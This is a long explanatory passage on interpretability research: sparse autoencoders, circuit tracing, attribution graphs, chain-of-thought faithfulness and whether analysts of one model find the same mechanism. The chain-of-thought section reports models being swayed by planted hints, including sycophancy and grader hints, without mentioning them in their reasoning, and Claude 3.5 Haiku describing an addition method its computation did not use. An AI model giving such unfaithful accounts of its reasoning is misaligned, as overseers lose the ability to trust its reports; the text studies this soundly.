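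The two-neuron layer that stored features A, B and C at 120 degrees shows what the penalty does. When only A is present, the layer holds (1, 0). An autoencoder with the right three directions can rebuild this exactly as A at strength 1, or as A at strength 2 plus B and C at strength 1 each, since B and C together cancel one unit of A. The squared error is 0 both times, but the penalty is λ for A alone and 4λ for the mixture, so training favours A alone. This is the right choice if features are rare, which is also the condition that makes overlap likely.

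The penalty on strengths also makes the autoencoder underestimate them. With λ at 0.2, the loss for the activations (1, 0) is lowest when A has a strength of 0.9, although A is fully present. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage and describe variants that avoid it. One variant keeps only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150, and does not penalize their size.

Absorption is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on feature labels. Suppose one feature marks words that start with S, another marks the word "short", and their directions are at right angles. When "short" appears, using both at strength 1 incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single merged feature pointing halfway between them can replace both at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to fold the general feature into the specific one, and the "starts with S" feature stays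 inactive on "short". Someone who took its label literally would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

### Testing a circuit by intervention

A list of features does not explain an output, because a model can represent something without using it. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. They choose inputs that trigger the behaviour and record the activations. Then they replace one component's activation, either with 0 or with the value it had on a different input, and check whether the output changes. Repeating this across the network gives a candidate set of components. Finally, they disable everything else to see whether that set can produce the behaviour alone.

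A researcher can try this by hand on the nine-parameter "exactly one" network. On the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 0. Setting h2 to 0 raises the output to 2, which is good evidence that h2 cancels the count when both inputs are on. On (1, 0), setting h2 to 0 changes nothing because it is already 0, so a researcher who tested only that input would think h2 did nothing. Backup components can mislead in a similar way. If either of two components can do a job alone, switching off one leaves the output unchanged, even though the model normally uses both.

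### Tracing one output through a substitute model

Testing millions of features one by one is slow, so it helps to have a good guess about which ones matter. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, get such guesses from a substitute model. They applied the method to an 18-layer test model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Both are transformers, the standard design for language models. Each layer of a transformer typically has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary small network that works on each position separately. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes in what the MLPs receive and predicts what they put out. Its loss is

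L = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ·Σ tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ)

where y is an MLP's real output, ŷ is the prediction, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the directions it writes to, and c is a constant. The function tanh climbs and then levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strong costs little more if it gets stronger.

Swapping every MLP for the transcoder gives a replacement model made of features that people can try to label. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since the researchers kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular output.

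Researchers therefore build a local version for one prompt at a time. They add the transcoder's errors back in as unexplained inputs and freeze the attention at the values it had in the original model. The local version then produces exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models take the same steps.

The frozen version is simple enough to draw as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from node s to node t has the weight

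A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t)

which is the strength of s times the connection between them. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can start at the output and work backward, asking at every node where its input came from. The full graph can have millions of edges. An algorithm prunes the nodes with little influence on the output, and people then label and group the rest.

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths. Some features respond to the rough size of the two numbers and lead to a sum of around 92. Others respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and lead to a sum that ends in 5. Together, these paths lead to the answer, 95.

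The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the output became 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the ones column and kept the tens digit. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for a final 9 are reversed, but the model gave 91. The experiment supports the claim that the model processes the last digit and the size separately, but the details of how it combines them remain uncertain.

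### How much of the output the graph accounts for

Ameisen and colleagues report several measures of how much of a model's computation their method captures, which give different impressions. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence, and errors supplied the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt; the rest started at errors. The average reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder and 11.5% for the smaller model's, although Haiku's had three times as many features.

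The researchers also tested directly whether the graph's steps match the model's. When they removed a feature from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. Changes made in the local version and in the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The graphs therefore seem to describe neighbouring steps better than they predict the end of a long chain.

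The method explains almost nothing about some outputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the right option, but it doesn't show how the model knew which option was right, because that step depends on attention, which the method freezes. On a request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which accompanied the release of the software for open-weight models, claims only that the graphs partially reveal a model's steps.

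Even a feature that looks clear can have the wrong label. Addition is unusual because researchers can check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had mislabelled several features by relying on examples of ordinary text. They had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, but it detects "6 plus 9". Nobody can run an exhaustive check like this for a feature that is supposed to represent harm or doubt.

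Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it could widen as models grow. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters, but most of the evidence comes from two model families, Llama and Gemma. In poorly tuned autoencoders, 10% to 50% of the features can be ones that almost never activate. An autoencoder that scores better on reconstruction and sparsity also does not reliably do better on the task it is meant for. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, conclude that explanation methods are far from covering all the behaviours of language models.

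### Short explanations and faithful ones

People can only use an explanation short enough to follow, but shortening it makes it less complete. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, an invented acronym, to four sizes. Completeness, which was 0.80 in the earlier example, is calculated here with everything removed by pruning counted as unexplained.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
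| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The most influential 27 nodes account for more than half of the total, and each further node adds less: going from 27 to 55 adds 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. The 27-node graph is a good choice for a reader with an hour, provided she knows that it leaves out about 40% of the total. The researchers' simplified diagrams are smaller still. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

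Omitting parts of an explanation can leave the rest accurate, but merging steps can make the explanation false. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. In the graph for a single capital-city analogy, it shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If the model builds up "Copenhagen" gradually, as the longer chain suggests, the shorter graph misdescribes the model, even though it accounts for more of the output.

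The short labels also hide variety. The researchers often write of a feature that makes the model produce a certain word, but "the *during* feature" is a name for a group of features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which approaches the problem from the output end. For each layer, they ask how a small change in the activations would alter the model's final layer, now or at later positions in the text. They average the answer over 1,000 prompts:

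J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in this layer)

J is a matrix because both layers hold many numbers. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce at some point. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these words can account for.

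Researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it when they read the model's middle layers with the lens. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method therefore failed at least 30% of the time in each model, even though the questions were selected for having one clear intermediate step.

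The same work gives a much lower figure for the J-space's share of the activations, never more than 10% of their variance. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things, as a further experiment showed. The researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% once they stopped it from influencing the J-space. For these questions, then, the answer depended mostly on a small share of the activity.

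The model doesn't rely mainly on its J-space for every task. Given a passage in Spanish, it had "Spanish" in its J-space whatever the task was. When researchers swapped this for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Seeing a concept in a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is using it for a particular output. Researchers can only tell by changing the concept and checking whether that output changes.

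The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and swapping number words worked poorly. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens uses the wrong direction for them. Averaging over prompts also approximates a curved function with a single straight line. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the resulting bias and proposes a correction that recovers correct intermediate concepts more often.

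### Building models that are readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should not try to explain black-box models for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article, she argued that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model only 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and a judge or doctor cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the outputs agree, the explanation may rely on different inputs from those the model uses.

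Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. Her main example was predicting reoffending, where a few if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring program that uses many more facts about each defendant. She added that when many different models fit the data equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. The wedge of equally accurate perceptron weights is one reason training is opaque, but on her argument, having many equally accurate models also gives designers a chance to choose one that people can read.

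The main reply to Rudin is that interpretable models work for tables, where each column already means something, but much less well for text and images. Nobody has found a list of rules that can translate a novel, for example. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) make the usual, similar distinction in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. They count linear regression and small decision trees as interpretable in themselves, and reserve added explanations for models too complex to be understood directly. The reply limits Rudin's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because bail and credit decisions mostly use tables.

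Her dilemma about explanations is less convincing because it assumes that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. The graph for 36 + 59 covers only one output, and researchers can test its predictions by experiment. Such an explanation can be useful without replacing the model, but it gives a defendant little protection if nobody has run the experiment for his case.

A newer line of work, which Barez and colleagues call "interpretability by design", tries to build neural networks that are readable from the start. In its 2025 work on sparse circuits, OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing almost all of their weights to be 0, so that each node had few connections. The researchers then chose a task and removed every part the model didn't need for it. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The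 remaining circuit is small enough to draw. A few nodes detect the opening mark and record which kind it is, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text.

A person can check this description part by part, almost as they could with the nine-parameter network. But making the weights sparser made the models less capable. Larger models softened the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The leading models have thousands of times as many, and few people would want to use the models that the method has made readable so far.

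### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This is the only explanation most users see, but it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

A model's written steps sometimes clearly help produce its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that suppressing the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 solved school-level maths problems lowered its scores much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. The researchers infer that the model can use its written text to store intermediate results it would otherwise hold internally. If so, the written steps are part of the process that produced the answer, though other things may have contributed too.

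Researchers test for those other things by planting one. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer, and look for cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint depended on its type:

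| Type of hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 53.9% |
| Grader | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 79.4% |

The consistency and sycophancy hints apply social pressure by citing an earlier answer or an expert's view, while the other two involve breaking a rule. The researchers expected the grader hints to be among the least acknowledged but found the reverse. Acknowledgment rates also varied by about 50 percentage points overall, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

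These rates let a reader estimate roughly how much to infer when a model's reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose an expert's remark swayed half of a set of answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 53.9% of those cases and never otherwise. Out of 100 answers, about 27 mention the remark, and it swayed about 23 of the other 73. A reader who sees no mention of it should lower the probability that it mattered from 50% to about 32%, which is far from ruling it out. Even a high rate would not show that the rest of the reasoning is reliable, since the test covers only the one influence that the researchers planted.

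A model's account of its reasoning can affect its answer only if the model writes the account first. In a companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is a correct way to get 95, but the researchers' graph of the model's computation contains no carried 1, only a path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum.

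## Do analysts of the same model find the same mechanism?

An analyst looking for a circuit inside a model must choose which inputs to test, how to switch components off, how to score the result and how much to leave out. Two careful analysts may choose differently and find different mechanisms in the same model. A user then has no obvious reason to believe one over the other. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often this happens.

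### Singling out one explanation

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data can determine its value. If someone reports only that two numbers add up to 10, the sum is identifiable but the two numbers are not, even if the report is repeated. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

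Analysts can explain the same network differently without contradicting each other. One may say that node h1 in the nine-parameter network counts how many inputs are on, and another that it shows whether any input is on. These explanations are compatible because "any" is a coarser description of the count. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations, which can mean different algorithms or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

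### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network on the "exactly one" function, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

They then tried to interpret each circuit by labelling its neurons with logical operations such as "and" or "or". They counted a set of labels as consistent if applying the labelled operations always gave the same result as running the neurons and labelling their output. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or about 45,500 in total.

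The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exactly one" and looking for neurons that could carry out their intermediate steps. They tested each candidate by copying activations between runs on different inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons that passed every test, with at least one for each algorithm.

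In the nine-parameter network, h1 counts the active inputs, but an analyst limited to on-off labels could describe it in two ways. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes h1 mean "at least one", and a cutoff between 1 and 2 makes it mean "both". Only the first works, because h2 already means "both", and if h1 did too, nothing would distinguish one active input from none.

In a network like the one Méloux and colleagues studied, an analyst can use either of two cutoffs to label a neuron on or off. They list all 24 readings of one circuit in another network of the same size. In half of them, one first-layer neuron marks "not both" and its neighbour marks "neither", and in the other half the two swap roles. Each neuron has two usable cutoffs, so each seems to hold something like a count of the inputs that are on. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring each label to be on or off. An analyst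 who allowed three-valued labels could describe both neurons without choosing between cutoffs.

The totals also include some near-duplicates. In that second network, 4 of the 56 formulas the researchers tried passed the copying test. But two of these differ from the other two only by a standard rule of logic for rewriting "and" as "or", so the four formulas amount to two algorithms. Even so, the location remains ambiguous, because two neurons encode whether at least one input is on, and either can fill that role in the explanation.

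When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

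These results matter because researchers can't search a large model exhaustively, so they often stop after finding one circuit and scoring it. Méloux and colleagues quote six earlier papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there were only one. In the small networks, a perfect score was no evidence that a circuit was unique. This may not hold for large language models, which are built differently and trained on much richer data, but nobody has shown that the ambiguity goes away at that scale.

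### One model, 15,840 analyses

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two auditors would file the same statement if they used the same tool on the same model with different but defensible settings.

He studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task where it must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. He varied seven choices: how to search for the circuit, how to switch components off, what to put in their place, how to score the result, where to set the size cutoff, how to word the prompts, and which random seed to use for picking them. Every option came from a published implementation. He published his hypotheses and decision rules before running the main experiment, so he couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

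The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cutoff, and the other 7,561 each produced one. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a simple claim about where in the model most of it lies and how large it is, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse".

Mahale measures disagreement with a flip rate, the probability that two different analyses drawn at random give different claims:

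F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. N(N − 1) is the number of ordered pairs of analyses, and n(n − 1) is the number of those pairs in which both gave that claim. If ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 over three claims, then 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, and F is 62/90, or about 69%.

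F was 73.2% for the 7,561 analyses. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of them, was that the behaviour comes from a large circuit mostly in the early layers. The next most common, made in 28.5%, was that it comes from a small circuit mostly in the late layers. Mahale proposed that a claim is fit to file only if a large enough share of defensible analyses support it, and his loosest standard was 80%.

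He then checked whether some single choice was responsible:

| What Mahale changed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same way of switching components off | 70.1% |
| Same scoring metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, and size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The scoring metric mattered most of the seven choices, partly because different metrics measure different things. Comprehensiveness measures how much the behaviour degrades without the circuit, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit performs alone. Two analysts who use different metrics can both be right, so their explanations need not be incompatible under Méloux and colleagues' definition. But even analysts who used the same metric disagreed in 59.4% of pairs.

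Circuit size, which results from the seven choices, made the biggest difference. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, and so did random selections of that size, because a circuit that large touches nearly every component. Among circuits of equal size with 2,000 connections or fewer, the claims differed in 34% to 58% of pairs, depending on the size. The 27.1% figure is therefore an average over large circuits, whose claims could hardly differ, and small ones, whose claims often did.

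Mahale also compared the circuits directly. The median pair had an overlap of 4%, meaning that of all the connections in either circuit, 4% were in both. A low overlap can reflect a difference in size as well as a difference in mechanism. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the large one contains the small one. Based on the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, about 47% of all pairs are so unequal in size that they couldn't overlap by more than 4%. The median is therefore weak evidence of how similar two circuits of the same size are.

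The study is also a preprint by one author and covers only one small model and one task. He has planned a replication on a second model, Pythia-160M, but has not run it. The flip rate treats every combination of settings as equally likely, but real analysts tend to share habits and default settings, so they might agree more often than 73.2% suggests.

### Are the different circuits really different?

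Circuit discovery still carries information about the model, though not enough for two analysts to expect the same answer. Mahale tested the method by comparing its circuits with random circuits of the same sizes, turned into claims in the same way. At equal size, random circuits disagreed in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 27.5% for discovered circuits. Without the control for size, discovered circuits disagreed more often than random ones, but that comparison is unfair because large random circuits nearly always give the same claim.

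Another reply is that circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. Mahale describes a 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept a task fixed, varied the input statistics, and found structurally different circuits that did the same thing. If that is common, analysts who find different circuits could still be describing one mechanism.

Mahale checked whether his circuits got the same examples right and wrong. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, which is barely more than chance predicts. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. He concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

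This answer is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits, which had just 10 connections and made up about a third of the total, were right on only about 51% of examples. They barely do the task, so their disagreement can't show that it has several mechanisms. The largest circuits were right on about 95% of examples and agreed with each other on 92%. Their kappa was still close to 0, because two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% by chance. The low kappa shows only that their few mistakes fall on different examples, which could happen if two circuits share a mechanism but each is missing a different minor part. So it is still unclear whether the larger circuits reflect one mechanism or several.

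### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with standard methods. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this error to what can go wrong when people explain neural networks. The equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find, yet several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of such networks.

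The paper separates four problems that people tend to lump together. First, an estimate can vary with the seed or the sample. Second, every explanation of the permitted kind can fit poorly. Third, several incompatible explanations can fit equally well, which is called non-identifiability. Fourth, researchers can measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by showing that a concept is readable from the activations and concluding that the network uses it.

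The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four and traces it to two causes. One is underspecification, where many explanations fit because the evidence is too thin. It mostly affects methods that look for patterns in activations, and researchers can reduce it by limiting the kinds of explanation they may propose. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. It mostly affects methods that switch components off, and researchers can reduce it by running more kinds of intervention.

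The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions it must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would then report how uncertain the result is, and if several explanations fit equally well, they would report the whole set. They would also run the same method on randomised copies of the network, and calculate

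p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the real network. With 100 copies, none of which matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers tried this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted whether a film review was favourable much better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better on any layer than on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. A randomised network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can probably learn which words occur in favourable reviews even if the network has learned nothing. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the later layers of Pythia-160M did significantly better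 than probes on randomised layers, which is evidence that training had added something.

This test can show that a method has found more than it would in a random network, but not that the explanation is the only one. All 85 circuits in the small "exactly one" network could pass it.

### Autoencoders that start from different random values

The problem also affects the features that circuits are made of. A sparse autoencoder, which learns a list of candidate features from a layer's activations, starts training from random numbers set by a seed. If it finds the features that the model uses, changing the seed shouldn't change the list much.

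Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if both the direction the autoencoder reads and the direction it writes were within about 46 degrees of the counterpart's. Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Those trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

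Many of the unshared features still had clear labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

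Larger autoencoders tend to agree less. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matching features fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest autoencoder also had twice as many features active at once, which Paulo and Belrose found reduces agreement, so size may not explain the whole drop. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because studies define a match differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures, and the strictest requires agreement on both the reading and the writing directions.

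A larger study suggests the instability is less serious than these figures imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They compared only the directions the autoencoders write, which is a looser test. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About half reappeared in nearly every run, about a tenth in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

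Removing some of the stable features made the autoencoder's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable features did little harm. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or parts of words. An analyst who keeps only the features that recur across seeds would therefore lose little of what the model uses to make its predictions, at least in this layer.

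Gerasimov and colleagues also propose an explanation for some of the unstable features. Suppose a layer's activations fill a flat plane evenly. One autoencoder could cover the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, like the triangle that stored features A, B and C. Another could use the same triangle turned by 60 degrees. Each can rebuild every point in the plane, but the closest directions in the two are 60 degrees apart, so a comparison would find no shared features. The team found that unstable features tend to occupy the same regions in every run, even though their directions differ. They also built artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in one plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. They note that this may not explain every unstable feature.

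The researchers ran the method on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control like the dead salmon. The features it found still got labels that scored well, but very few reappeared when the seed changed. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, and reappearance across seeds is a better test.

### Do separately trained models share features?

A stronger reply is that different models tend to learn the same things, an idea often called universality. If two models trained separately both represent a concept, the concept is unlikely to be an accident of one analyst's autoencoder. Barez and colleagues list universality among the field's core hypotheses. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found corresponding features in language models with different architectures.

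*PhysSAE* (2026) studies smaller networks trained to solve physics equations. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds found quite different features in the same network, with an average similarity of about 0.35 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. But the paper reports that its measure of where the causal effects lie was stable across separately trained networks. So analysts might agree on where a network does a computation but disagree on how to divide that computation into features.

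Features can match partly because the autoencoders used to find them started from the same random seed. This probably happened in a study, discussed by Paulo and Belrose, that matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team that trained the autoencoders that they had all started from the same seed. Even good evidence that models share features would leave much of the ambiguity about circuits unresolved, because many circuits can connect the same features.

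### Adding requirements until one explanation is left

If many explanations pass a test, a harder test may leave only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An analyst tests three possible circuits, setting any node outside the circuit being tested to 0.

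| Test | Network | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X is 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest doesn't identify the right one, because "A" and "B" are equally small and there is no reason to prefer either. Setting each node by hand rules out both and leaves "A and B", the correct circuit. Running fewer tests could not have narrowed the choice, because an explanation that passes a set of tests also passes any part of that set.

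The example is easy because the analyst already knows which nodes to change. In a large model, finding interventions that distinguish the explanations is the hard part. More interventions are not always enough. For example, the 159 placements in the "exactly one" network had already passed a test that copied activations from one run to another.

For autoencoders, the choice of training method affects how stable the features are. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on the same layer of GPT-2, each with about 60 features active at a time:

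| Type of autoencoder | Variation in activations captured | Features found in almost every run | Features found in almost no run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 64 largest strengths | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Keeps the largest, trained for several limits at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned cutoff for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Keeping only the largest strengths avoids the shrinkage caused by a penalty and gives a better reconstruction, but the features are less stable. About 8% of them were still unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens. The researchers got a more stable autoencoder by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly from there. It reconstructed the activations almost as well.

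But stable features can still be wrong. The penalty that makes autoencoders learn similar features across runs also encourages absorption, which folds a general feature into a more specific one. If every run contains this error, analysts will agree on a misleading label.

Another response is to stop insisting on a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. That is reasonable as long as the explanations are consistent on what the user needs to know. Any of the 85 circuits can be used to predict the output of the "exactly one" network. But someone who wants to change the network's behaviour by editing the neuron for "both inputs are on" has to know which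 neuron that is, and the readings identify different neurons.

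## Is opacity a fact about the model or about the analyst?

Analysts who study the same network can explain it differently, partly because of the network and partly because of their methods. A network's opacity may similarly come from the network or from the analyst. It is a human limitation if someone cleverer or better equipped could understand the network, but it seems to belong to the network if no possible knower could. Philosophers disagree about this, and their answers depend on whether they imagine the knower having more computing power, fuller records or better concepts.

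### Opaque now, always, or to anyone

Boge and Grünke rewrite Humphreys' definitions in logical notation and add a stronger one, fundamental opacity. Apart from a clause that holds the person's nature fixed, the conditions look like this:

| Kind of opacity | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ∃i (R ∧ ¬K) | Person X lacks at least one relevant fact at time t |
| Essential | ∀t ∃i (R ∧ ¬K) | At every time, X lacks at least one relevant fact |
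| Fundamental | ∀X ∀t ∃i (R ∧ ¬K) | At every time, every possible knower lacks at least one relevant fact |

Here i is a piece of information about the process, R means that i is relevant to X at t, and K means that X knows i at t. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The definition of essential opacity puts "for every time" before "there is at least one fact", so the unknown fact can change from one moment to the next. Someone reading through a trillion parameters can learn any one of them, but she never knows them all at once, because she will have forgotten the first ones long before she reaches the last.

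Humphreys required that X *cannot* know everything relevant, while Boge and Grünke's notation requires only that X never does. They justify the change by pointing out that what is impossible never happens, but many possible things never happen either. If a borrower dies without ever seeing her lender's scoring formula, their notation makes the formula essentially opaque to her, although nothing in human nature kept her from reading it. It seems better to replace "does not know" with "could not know" in both of the stronger conditions.

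Examples of fundamental opacity are hard to find under either reading. Boge and Grünke take their candidate from David Bohm's version of quantum theory, in which a particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal. They doubt that a neural network's computation contains anything that is undiscoverable in this way.

### What Laplace's demon could follow

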